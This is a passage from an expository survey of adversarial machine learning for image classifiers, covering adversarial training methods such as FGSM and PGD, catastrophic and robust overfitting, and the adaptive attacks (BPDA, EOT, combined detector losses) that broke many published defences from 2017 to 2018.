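Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio extended the method to ImageNet in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. They replaced half of the images in each training batch with one-step adversarial versions. When they used FGSM for both training and testing, the network classified 76.6% of clean images correctly and 88.7% of FGSM images with ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale, so the attack raised accuracy instead of lowering it.

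"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" uses the term label leaking for cases where an adversarially trained network classifies FGSM examples more accurately than clean images. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, and its single step alters the image in a simple, predictable way, so a network can learn to recognise the alteration and infer the label from it. The effect disappeared when the step was aimed at the least likely class, which does not require the correct label. Accuracy was then 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% at ε = 8. The effect also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their output is more varied. The MNIST network from 2014 also leaked labels, but only 79 out of 10,000 at ε = 0.3, too few to notice among the errors that the attack caused.

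Even without label leaking, adversarial training on ImageNet raised accuracy under the one-step least-likely-class attack at ε = 16 from 29.5% to 73.9%, and lowered accuracy on clean images by less than one point. But when Kurakin and colleagues ran the same attack in many small steps, the trained network's accuracy was only 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for an ordinary network. They also tried training on iterative examples but saw no benefit, and thought this kind of training might require much larger networks.

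### How one-step training masks gradients

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) explained why robustness to single-step attacks did not carry over to multi-step attacks. Single-step training minimises the loss only at the one point that FGSM returns for each image. A network can reach a low loss there either by resisting every perturbation within the budget or by having a loss that curves so sharply around each image that the gradient no longer leads to damaging perturbations. The training loss is near zero in both cases. Because FGSM depends on the parameters that training adjusts, training can weaken the attack instead of making the classifier more robust.

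They tested this on the ImageNet network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained. A one-step attack using the network's own gradient caused an error rate of 26.6%, while examples made on an undefended network caused 36.3%. A transferred attack that beats a direct one is a sign of gradient masking, as it was with defensive distillation. The same sign had appeared on a small scale in the 2014 MNIST network, which had an error rate of 19.6% on transferred examples and 17.9% on examples made on the network itself.

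The gradients of distilled networks had vanished, but here the average gradient was larger than on an ordinary network (0.17 against 0.10). It simply pointed in an unhelpful direction. Tramèr and colleagues therefore moved the image a short random distance before computing the gradient:

x′ = x + α·sign(random noise)

x″ = x′ + (ε − α)·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x′, y))

The targeted form, which steps from x′ towards the least likely class, raised the error rate from 26.6% to 64.8% with α = ε/2. Two ordinary gradient steps raised it to only 58.3%, so close to the image, a random direction was more effective than the network's gradient.

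An MNIST network trained on this random-start attack kept more than 90% accuracy under the same attack but only 18.0% under PGD. Tramèr and colleagues had more success when they generated some of the training examples on other, fixed networks, whose gradients did not change during training. For their largest network, this reduced the highest error rate under transferred attacks from 34.5% to 27.0%, but white-box iterative attacks still succeeded.

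The clearest demonstration came from Mądry and colleagues, who trained the same CIFAR-10 network in three ways and attacked each version with a budget of 8/255:

| Trained on | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under 7-step PGD | Under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

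The FGSM-trained network is by far the most robust of the three against FGSM but the least robust against PGD. It apparently leaks labels, because it classifies FGSM images more accurately than clean ones. It also masks its gradients. An independently trained ordinary network correctly classified 75.8% of the FGSM examples made on the FGSM-trained network, compared with 21.3% of those made on another ordinary network.

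### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues began with a statement of what a robust network should achieve, and only then chose an attack to train with:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over permitted δ ]

Statisticians have studied min-max problems of this form since Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem of finding the perturbation within a fixed budget that produces the largest loss. The outer minimisation is training, which adjusts the classifier to reduce that loss. A loss below 0.69 guarantees a correct prediction, so if the largest loss on an image is below that level, no attack within the budget can succeed.

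Nobody can compute the largest loss that an allowed perturbation can cause in a large network. An attack finds a perturbation whose loss is at most this maximum, so adversarial training minimises a lower bound on it. The bound can fall to zero while the maximum stays high, as happened with FGSM. A stronger attack makes the bound tighter, which is why Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD.

The training loop is short:

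1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Hold the parameters fixed and run PGD on each image from a random starting point.
3. Replace the images with their attacked versions and keep the correct labels.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters at the attacked images, and update the parameters.
5. Repeat with the next batch.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD only once per image in each pass through the data, since the next pass would use a new random start. Unlike Goodfellow and colleagues, they left clean images out of the loss.

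### Danskin's theorem and its assumptions

The parameter update treats each perturbation as a constant, although the worst perturbation changes whenever the parameters do. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies this under certain conditions. Let φ(θ) be the largest loss that any permitted perturbation causes on one image. If the loss is smooth in θ and exactly one perturbation δ* attains the maximum, then

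∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

The gradient of the loss at the worst example is also the gradient of the worst-case loss, because the two functions are almost the same close to θ.

Real networks do not fully meet the theorem's conditions. Rectified linear units and max-pooling make the loss non-smooth at some points, although Mądry and colleagues reasonably expected training never to land exactly on one. More seriously, PGD finds local maxima, which may not be global. They argued that the theorem still applies within a smaller region where the local maximum is the highest point, so each update makes progress against the perturbations in that region. Their argument does not guarantee progress against a worse perturbation elsewhere.

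They also claimed that the gradient at any maximiser gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. This is false when two perturbations tie for the highest loss. Suppose a network has one parameter, θ, and perturbations A and B cause losses of 1 + θ and 1 − θ. At θ = 0 both losses are 1. If an update based on A lowers θ to −0.1, the loss under A falls to 0.9, but the loss under B, and therefore the worst-case loss, rises to 1.1. Training against an attack that always returned A would keep lowering θ and make the network steadily more vulnerable to B. PGD's random start makes this less likely, because some runs will return B.

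The evidence for PGD training is mainly experimental. The loss on PGD examples fell steadily during training, and the trained networks withstood attacks they had not been trained on.

### Network size and the 2017 results

A robust classifier needs a more complicated boundary than an ordinary one because it has to separate the whole box of permitted perturbations around each training image, rather than just the images themselves. When Mądry and colleagues trained small MNIST networks on PGD examples, the networks gave every image the same class, although they could learn the task from clean images. On CIFAR-10, making a PGD-trained network's layers ten times wider raised its clean accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3% and its accuracy under 20-step PGD from 43.7% to 45.8%.

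"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" (Madry et al., 2017) reports that an MNIST network adversarially trained at ε = 0.3 had an accuracy of 98.8% on clean images, 95.6% under FGSM and 89.3% under the strongest PGD attack. The paper calls its CIFAR-10 result, 45.8% accuracy under PGD, "still far from satisfactory".

MNIST was probably an unusually easy case. When Mądry and colleagues inspected the trained network, they found that its first layer used only three of its 32 filters, each with a single nonzero weight. These filters set every pixel below some threshold to zero, which removes small perturbations from a black background. Tramèr and colleagues noted that turning MNIST pixels black or white gave similar robustness without adversarial training. No such simple rule exists for colour photographs. Even on MNIST, thresholding did not fully explain the robustness,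 because when Mądry and colleagues built these features into networks by hand, PGD fooled those networks on every test image.

### The cost of training

Adversarial training with N-step PGD requires N input gradients for each training image, in addition to the parameter gradient used in ordinary training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, reran Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 code on one graphics card, and training took 4,966 minutes, nearly three and a half days.

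"Free" adversarial training, a 2019 method by Ali Shafahi and colleagues, reduces the computation required by calculating the input and parameter gradients in the same backward pass. It uses each batch several times in a row, updating the perturbations and the parameters together. With this method, the same CIFAR-10 task took 674 minutes.

Wong and colleagues returned to FGSM but started from a random perturbation within the budget, then took one step of 1.25ε and clipped the result. After only 6.3 minutes of training, the network reached 45% accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

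Most of the saving came from two other changes by Wong and colleagues, lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls, which let them train for far fewer epochs (passes through the training data). With the same improvements, seven-step PGD took 17.5 minutes to reach 45%. In longer runs, PGD training reached 50.7% in 69 minutes, while the one-step method reached 46.1% in 12 minutes. One-step training was thus about three to six times faster than PGD, but less robust in the longer runs.

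Wong and colleagues concluded that strong attacks are needed to evaluate defences but not to train them. Results on small MNIST networks supported this. At ε = 0.1, an exact solver proved that 96.8% of test images were safe on a network trained with FGSM, compared with 96.7% on one trained with PGD. On CIFAR-10, however, the result depended on the FGSM step size. The network kept 46.1% accuracy under PGD when trained with a step of 10/255, but 0% with a step of 16/255.

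### Catastrophic overfitting

In the failed runs, the networks became robust and then lost that robustness, usually within one epoch. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) recorded it in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, on a CIFAR-10 network trained with plain FGSM. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, which would have looked like a sudden improvement to anyone monitoring only the training attack.

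FGSM finds the best perturbation if the gradient is the same everywhere within the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested how close this was to being true by measuring the cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby. A cosine of 1 means the two gradients point the same way. During the collapse, the cosine dropped from 0.95 to 0.05, so the gradient at the image gave almost no information about the gradient elsewhere within the budget.

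Wong and colleagues had suggested that a random start prevents collapse by making the training examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing every pixel in PGD's perturbations to change by exactly ε, so that no examples fell in the interior of the perturbation budget. Training still worked, reaching 50.6% accuracy against PGD attacks, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD training.

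Their own explanation is that a random start followed by clipping makes the perturbation shorter on average, and the linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. At a budget of 8/255, the perturbation's average L2 length is about the same as if every pixel changed by 7/255. FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start reached 45.4% accuracy, against 45.6% with the random start. The random start also only extended the range of budgets at which FGSM training worked, from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 the network's accuracy collapsed to 0%. Free training and two-step PGD training collapsed too, at larger budgets.

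This qualifies the claim that a weak attack is good enough for training. FGSM is adequate while the loss is nearly linear over the budget, but nothing in the FGSM objective keeps it that way. Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a term that does, called GradAlign:

penalty = 1 − cos(∇ₓL at x, ∇ₓL at x + η)

where η is a random perturbation within the budget. GradAlign prevented collapse on CIFAR-10 even at 32/255, but it made training about three times slower than with FGSM alone.

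Other researchers have tried larger random noise, step sizes that adapt during training, and starting points taken from earlier perturbations, as *SORA* (2026) describes. Researchers still have not agreed on what causes the collapse. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) attributes it to the network forgetting features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares it to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants during training, with the FGSM perturbation acting as the trigger. This explanation is similar to the idea of label leaking.

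Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, asked why further training does not undo catastrophic overfitting. Pan saved a network's parameters every 100 batches, along with a running average of them. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged parameters stayed robust throughout. Along a straight line from the averaged parameters to the collapsed ones, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while robustness fell by 69% to 77%. Because the loss is almost flat in that direction, its gradient does little to move the network back towards the robust parameters.

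To prevent collapse, Pan resets the parameters to their running average whenever accuracy under PGD on held-out images drops more than eight points below its best value. When resets were combined with a new one-step training method, none of the four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, whereas two of the four had collapsed without resets. The evidence is thin, as Pan acknowledges, since four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%. Resets also did not prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, where the running average eventually drifts as well.

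### One-step and multi-step training compared in 2026

Published results for fast methods are hard to compare because researchers use different networks, training schedules and data. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained more than 20 methods under the same conditions, three times each. They measured robustness with AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks. Some of their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 were:

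| Training method | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% | 33 minutes |
| FGSM with random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 32 minutes |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 79.4% | 48.0% | 94 minutes |
| LIET (one-step) | 80.7% | 50.0% | 43 minutes |
| PGD | 85.4% | 44.3% | 116 minutes |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 50.5% | 117 minutes |

Plain FGSM scores above zero because Pan and Yao kept the version of each network that did best under PGD on held-out images, which would normally come from before any collapse. LIET, which limits the label information available to the training attack, came within half a point of the best PGD result and took 37% as long. The two were also within half a point of each other on the harder CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet datasets. Pan is the lead author of both LIET and the benchmark, so an independent comparison would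 be valuable.

Weight averaging, which uses the running average of the parameters as the final network, added six points to PGD training. This gain is larger than the gap between the best one-step and multi-step methods, so a comparison that averages weights for only one method can easily make the worse method look better.

Resets and early stopping can respond only to failures that the monitoring attack detects, and the benchmark results suggest that PGD can miss some. ELLE, a one-step method, averaged 50.7% accuracy under ten-step PGD but only 32.5% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25 points over three runs. At least one run must have lost most of its robustness without ten-step PGD detecting it. Pan later reported a similar case, in which a network did well under PGD on held-out images but had lost its robustness on test images.

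### Robust overfitting

Training with PGD largely avoids the sudden collapse at standard budgets, but accuracy under attack gradually declines on test images while it keeps rising on the training images. Leslie Rice, Wong and Kolter drew attention to this problem, known as robust overfitting, in 2020. According to *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025), it begins shortly after the learning rate is first reduced.

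*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) tracked individual test images from the point in PGD training when the network was most robust to the end of training. By then, the network had lost its robustness on 10.21% of the images. It still classified the clean versions correctly, so clean accuracy would not have revealed the loss.

FGSM causes catastrophic overfitting, but the choice of attack does not explain robust overfitting in the same way. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that FGSM training with GradAlign never led to catastrophic overfitting, even over 200 epochs, but the network still became slightly less robust on test images when training ran for longer than 30. A shortage of data is a likelier cause. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites results showing that robust learning can need far more labelled examples than ordinary learning, even in simple models. Researchers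 usually stop training early, or keep the version of the network that performs best against an attack on held-out images. Goodfellow and colleagues did this in 2014, using FGSM as the attack.

### The loss of clean accuracy

FGSM training slightly improved the 2014 MNIST network's accuracy on clean images, and one-step training lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet by less than one point. Clean accuracy fell further once the training attack was strong enough to produce real robustness. In Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, PGD training lowered it from 95.2% to 87.3% on the wide network and from 92.7% to 79.4% on the narrower one.

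Accuracy falls as the perturbation budget grows. Wong and colleagues found that ImageNet networks trained with the "free" method had a clean accuracy of 64.4% at a budget of 2/255 and 60.4% at 4/255. Their accuracy under PGD at those budgets was 43.3% and 31.1%.

Adversarial training may reduce accuracy on clean images because it teaches the network to ignore the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described, which help classify those images. Larger networks lose less accuracy, perhaps because they can learn more of the robust features.

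TRADES, a 2019 variant of adversarial training by Hongyang Zhang and colleagues, lets the trainer choose the balance between robustness and clean accuracy. Its loss is the ordinary loss on the clean image plus a penalty for any difference between the network's predictions on the clean and attacked versions. Giving the penalty more weight favours robustness. TRADES does not remove robust overfitting, but in the experiment that tracked individual test images, 7.32% of them lost their robustness under TRADES, compared with 10.21% under PGD training.

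The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy was still evident in 2026. Among the one-step methods that Pan and Yao tested on CIFAR-100, SSAT had the highest clean accuracy, at 66.8%, but only 18.8% accuracy under AutoAttack. LIET had 50.5% clean accuracy and 26.6% under AutoAttack. High clean accuracy in an adversarially trained network can therefore indicate that the training attack was too weak. Pan's measurements showed that clean accuracy is also high after collapse.

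### Perturbations outside the training budget

Adversarial training does not directly train a network to resist perturbations that the training attack never produces. Kurakin and colleagues found that one-step training with a fixed ε made a network robust only at that exact value, so they drew a different ε at random for each image. PGD training depends less on the exact ε because PGD can use any perturbation up to that size. Mądry and colleagues' networks did at least as well at smaller values of ε as at the training value. Above the training value, the protection weakened, and on MNIST it did so abruptly.

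Protection under a different distance measure is harder to judge. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network only against L∞ perturbations but reported good accuracy under L2 perturbations as large as 4.5, enough to confuse some people. The reported accuracy is probably too high, because the network's first layer sets dark pixels to zero. A small change to one of these pixels therefore has no effect, and its gradient is zero. An L2 attacker is allowed to change a few of them by far more than 0.3, but PGD can't use the gradient to choose which ones.

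## Attacks fitted to each defence, 2017 to 2018

By 2017 many researchers tested their defences with PGD or the Carlini-Wagner attack, and a growing number of defences seemed to withstand both, but most of these still had adversarial examples. FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner all follow the gradient of a function that measures how close the classifier is to an error. The attack optimises the wrong function if a defence adds a filter or detector that the function leaves out, and it has no useful direction to follow if a defence masks its gradients, as defensive distillation did. Testing such a defence requires an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of that defence.

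The high-level representation guided denoiser, a 2017 defence by Fangzhou Liao and colleagues, shows the first problem. It is a network that cleans each image before passing it to an ordinary classifier, and it won a competition against more than 100 attacks that had no access to it. Liao's team also ran a "white-box" test, but they made the adversarial examples on the classifier alone, as if the attacker did not know about the denoiser. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues repeated that test on ImageNet in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018), with a budget of 2/255, and accuracy stayed at 75%. They then ran PGD on the denoiser and classifier as a single network, and accuracy fell to 0%.

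Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, also reduced its accuracy to 0%, at 4/255, using unmodified PGD. They argued that security against an attacker unaware of the defence has little value, because many earlier defences already had it and any serious attacker would consider that there might be a defence.

### Ten detectors

Some researchers gave up on classifying adversarial examples correctly and tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors from seven papers, using targeted attacks under three threat models:

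- A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a detector exists and attacks the classifier alone.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector and all its parameters.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows how the defender trained the detector but has no access to it, and attacks a substitute trained in the same way on other data.

The table shows the main results for the first two. The distances are average L2 distances to the adversarial examples, before and after adding the detector.

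| Detector | Generic Carlini-Wagner attack | Attack fitted to the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | Caught 98.5% on MNIST | 2.05 to 2.26 on MNIST |
| Separate detection network | Caught 98% on MNIST | 2.05 to 2.31 on MNIST |
| Detection network reading the classifier's inner layers | Caught 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false alarms | 0.169 to 0.227 on CIFAR-10 |
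| Principal components of the image | Worked on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Evaded |
| Classifier limited to the first principal components | Not tested separately | Easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network |
| Principal components of inner layers | First stage caught 62% on MNIST, with 37% false alarms | Not needed |
| Statistical test on sets of images | Missed sets of 100 on MNIST and 10,000 on CIFAR-10 | Not needed |
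| Density of the last hidden layer's outputs | Worked on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | 2.05 to 3.81 on MNIST |
| Disagreement between randomised copies | Caught 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 | 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST; about five times larger on CIFAR-10 |
| Blurring the image | Corrected 80% of low-confidence examples | No increase |

Carlini and Wagner found that six of the ten detectors were much weaker than believed even against the generic attack. Against fitted attacks, five of the ten added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. The randomised detector is hard to place in these groups because its largest effect was on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one they had not completely broken, although the adversarial examples that fooled it on CIFAR-10 still looked like the originals.

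Fooling a separate detector and the classifier at once requires a loss that covers both. Let Z(x)ᵢ be the classifier's logit for class i, and let D(x) be the detector's output, which is positive when it flags the image. Carlini and Wagner combined them into one classifier with an extra class, N + 1, for flagged images:

G(x)ᵢ = Z(x)ᵢ for the N ordinary classes

G(x)ₙ₊₁ = (D(x) + 1) · max Z(x)ⱼ for the extra class (here n = N)

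As long as the largest ordinary logit is positive, the extra class has the highest logit exactly when the detector flags the image. The attacker can then run the usual Carlini-Wagner attack on G. Suppose the attack has changed the cat photograph's logits to 3.0 for cat, 3.2 for dog (the target) and 1.0 for fox. The classifier now labels the image "dog", but if D is 0.5, the extra logit is 1.5 × 3.2 = 4.8. The margin, which is the highest other logit minus the target's, is 4.8 − 3.2 = 1.6, so the attack continues. If D falls to −0.2 while the ordinary logits stay the same, the extra logit is 2.56 and the margin is 3.0 − 3.2 = −0.2, so the image now fools both the classifier and the detector.

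The form of the loss matters as much as what it includes. When the attack used a similar combined function, the randomised detector still caught 60% of the examples. That detector measures disagreement between probabilities, so no single value of the constant c worked. Carlini and Wagner had found the same problem with probability-based objectives in 2016. They then fixed the randomness in several copies of the network and added up the copies' logit margins, so that every copy had to output the target class, and this attack succeeded 98% of the time. An evaluator who had stopped after the first fitted attack would have reported that the defence was fairly strong.

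Some detectors also relied on quirks of MNIST. Its border pixels are almost always black, and a typical attack brightens them slightly, which shows up clearly in the last principal components. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such border, and the difference between clean and attacked images in those components disappeared.

The limited-knowledge attack also worked against the detector with an extra class, where examples made on a substitute model succeeded 98% of the time at an average distance of 5.3. The same procedure needed a distance of 5.1 against an unprotected network.

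### Obfuscated gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, turned to the defences accepted that year at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. They use "obfuscated gradients", a term close in meaning to gradient masking, for cases where following the gradient does not lead to an adversarial example. They distinguish three kinds:

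- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the defence includes a non-differentiable step or causes numerical errors. Thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones, has this effect.
- Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next, because the defence is random. One such defence resizes and pads each image at random.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients shrink towards zero or grow out of control, usually because the defence runs a network many times in succession. PixelDefend, which repairs an image value by value, is an example.

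ICLR accepted thirteen papers on defences in 2018. Nine of these claimed robustness to white-box attacks without proof, according to a conference talk by Athalye and colleagues. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. Attacks fitted to each defence completely broke six of the seven and partly broke the seventh, Defense-GAN.

| Defence | Dataset | Kind of obfuscated gradient | Accuracy under the fitted attack |
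|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | Shattered, in some cases also stochastic | 1% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic Activation Pruning | CIFAR-10 | Stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Vanishing or exploding | 9% |
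| Defense-GAN | MNIST | Vanishing or exploding | 55% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | None found | 16% |
| PGD adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | None found | 47% |

For most of the defences, the budget was an L∞ distance of 0.031, or about 8/255. It was 0.015 for cascade adversarial training, and the attackers used L2 distance instead for input transformations and Defense-GAN. One version of the paper gives the count as seven out of eight because it omits cascade adversarial training. That version also lists 0% accuracy for Defense-GAN, but that figure is for an attack on an idealised form of the defence.

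Mądry and colleagues' PGD adversarial training was the strongest of the nine defences. Athalye and colleagues found no sign of obfuscated gradients in it and could not substantially refute any of the claims made for it. They noted that it was hard to apply to ImageNet and that training on L∞ perturbations gives only limited protection against attacks under other distance metrics.

Adding PixelDefend to adversarial training gave no extra robustness. Adding thermometer encoding gave 30% accuracy, lower than adversarial training alone. Its designers had trained the network against their own, weaker attack.

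### Replacing a step on the backward pass

A computer finds an input gradient in two passes. The forward pass runs the image through the network and computes the loss. The backward pass works from the loss back to the pixels, multiplying the slopes of all the steps. If one step has a slope of zero, the product is zero.

Athalye and colleagues' remedy, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), keeps the real step on the forward pass and uses a smooth substitute on the backward pass. Many defences apply a preprocessing step g to the image before an ordinary classifier f. Since g is meant to clean the image without changing it much, g(x) ≈ x, and the simplest substitute is a step that changes nothing, whose slope is 1:

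∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x = x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at x = g(x̂)

The attacker preprocesses the current image, computes the gradient of the undefended classifier at the result, and uses that gradient to update the unprocessed image.

Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.2. The image has two pixels, x = (0.35, 0.45), and the classifier is correct when the margin

m = u₁ − u₂ + 0.15

is positive, where u₁ and u₂ are the rounded values. Both pixels round to 0.4, so the margin is 0.15. Changing either pixel by a tiny amount leaves its rounded value the same, so the true gradient is (0, 0), and neither FGSM nor PGD can move from this point.

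BPDA ignores the rounding on the backward pass and gets a gradient of (1, −1). To lower the margin, the attacker reduces the first pixel and raises the second. With steps of 0.04 and an L∞ budget of 0.1, the attack proceeds as follows:

| Step | Image | After rounding | Margin with rounding | Margin without rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.35, 0.45) | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 1 | (0.31, 0.49) | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.15 | −0.03 |
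| 2 | (0.27, 0.53) | (0.2, 0.6) | −0.25 | −0.11 |

The first step leaves the rounded values unchanged but moves the unrounded values closer to the points where they would round differently. The second step moves them past both points, and the defended classifier makes an error.

The last column shows why the real rounding has to stay on the forward pass. An attacker who removed it from both passes would see a negative margin after the first step and stop, even though the defended classifier was still right. Athalye and colleagues found that using the substitute on both passes was sometimes completely ineffective and often much less effective than BPDA.

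This simple substitute worked on JPEG compression and on rounding colours to fewer levels, two of the input transformations that Chuan Guo and colleagues had studied. It also worked on Pixel Deflection, a 2018 defence that randomly replaces some pixels with their neighbours and removes the resulting noise. Athalye and Carlini reduced Pixel Deflection's ImageNet accuracy to 0% at 4/255.

Thermometer encoding needs a different substitute because its output does not look like the input. With ten levels, a pixel value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Digit k is 1 if the pixel value is above k/10, so it jumps from 0 to 1 at that threshold and is flat everywhere else. On the backward pass, Athalye and colleagues replaced digit k with min(max(x − k/10, 0), 1), which has a slope of 1 above the threshold. Rounding this value up gives the original digit, although they wrote that rounding down does. For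 0.66, the first value is 0.56, which rounds down to 0, but the first digit is 1.

Jacob Buckman and colleagues, who designed thermometer encoding, reported 50% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.031 without adversarial training. BPDA reduced accuracy to 1% at half that budget.

### Averaging over the defence's randomness

When a defence is random, one gradient describes only one random version of the classifier, and a step that fools that version may not fool the next. The remedy is Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* had introduced in 2017. If the defence applies a random transformation t before the classifier f, the attacker optimises the average output over all transformations. The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so a sample of k transformations gives an estimate:

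∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) · Σ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x))

The attacker draws a new sample at every step. Over many steps, the perturbation comes to work against the whole range of transformations.

Cihang Xie and colleagues' defence resizes a 299-pixel-wide image to a random width from 299 to 330 pixels, then places it at random in a black frame 331 pixels wide. Their strongest attack optimised against a small, fixed set of sizes and positions and reduced accuracy to 32.8%. They thought an attack on many more would be "computationally impossible", since there are about 12,500 combinations. Athalye and colleagues used EOT, which does not have to try every combination, to reduce accuracy to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong ten times out of ten.

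Athalye and colleagues made a mistake in their attack on another random defence. *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (2018) describes a method that randomly sets some of a network's neurons to zero while it classifies an image, and scales up the rest. Neurons with small outputs are the most likely to be set to zero. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients per step and reported 0% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.031.

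*Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020) showed that the attackers had tested a weaker version of the defence. The original defence averages its predictions over many random passes, while Carlini's re-implementation used a single pass. To keep accuracy on clean images at about 83%, he doubled the number of random draws that decide which neurons to keep, so the network dropped fewer of them. Against the correct version, the published attack reached its target class less than half the time, even after 10,000 steps.

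Examples transferred from the undefended network succeeded 70% of the time, which suggested that its gradients were more useful. Dhillon and Carlini therefore kept the random pruning on the forward pass and omitted it from the backward pass. This use of BPDA reduced accuracy to 0.1%. The original conclusion still held, although the evidence for it had been wrong for two years. They found the error only because both groups had published their code. They also warned that BPDA uses a strictly incorrect gradient and in many cases makes an attack worse.

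### Defences that run in a loop

PixelDefend, by Yang Song and colleagues, uses a generative model, a network that estimates how likely an image is. Before classification, it sets each pixel in turn to the most likely value within a fixed distance of the original. Differentiating through this process requires multiplying the slopes of a very long chain of steps. A hundred slopes of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003, and a hundred slopes of 1.1 to about 13,800, so the result can easily be too small or too large to use.

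Song and colleagues considered a direct attack on the full defence impractical and reported 46% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.031. BPDA lowered accuracy to 9%. It avoids differentiating through the chain of repair steps by treating the whole process as if it left the image unchanged when computing gradients.

Defense-GAN works in a similar way, replacing each image with the closest one that a generator network G can produce. Athalye and colleagues first tried a third remedy, reparameterisation. They wrote the adversarial image as G(z) and searched over the generator's input z, which requires differentiating through the generator only once. This always found adversarial examples that the generator can produce exactly, so a perfect version of the defence would leave them unchanged. The real defence finds the closest image only approximately, and it altered these examples enough that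 they no longer fooled the classifier. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA, which succeeded on 45% of the images.

### Symptoms of gradient masking

A non-differentiable step is often easy to spot in a defence's code, but networks can also learn to mask their gradients during training. Athalye and colleagues list several test results that should not occur if the gradients are useful:

- **A single-step attack beats an iterated one.** An iterated attack can go anywhere that a single step can and corrects its direction along the way. If it does worse, it has probably become stuck at a local maximum of the loss.
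- **A black-box attack beats a white-box one.** The white-box attacker knows more, so a worse result suggests that the gradients are of little use, as with defensive distillation. For adversarially trained thermometer encoding, examples transferred from another network left 67% accuracy, compared with 80% for the designers' white-box attack.
- **An attack with an unlimited budget does not reach 100% success.** Such an attacker could replace the image with one from another class, so any classifier that does not always give the same answer must fail. When Defense-GAN's designers ran a Carlini-Wagner attack with no distance limit, it fooled their strongest model less than 5% of the time.
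- **Random search finds examples that a gradient attack missed.** Random perturbations rarely fool a classifier, as the experiments of 2013 and 2014 had shown. If 100,000 random points within the budget include an adversarial example that the gradient did not lead to, the gradient is a poor guide.

In a second talk, Athalye and colleagues added that accuracy should never rise as the budget grows, because every perturbation allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one.

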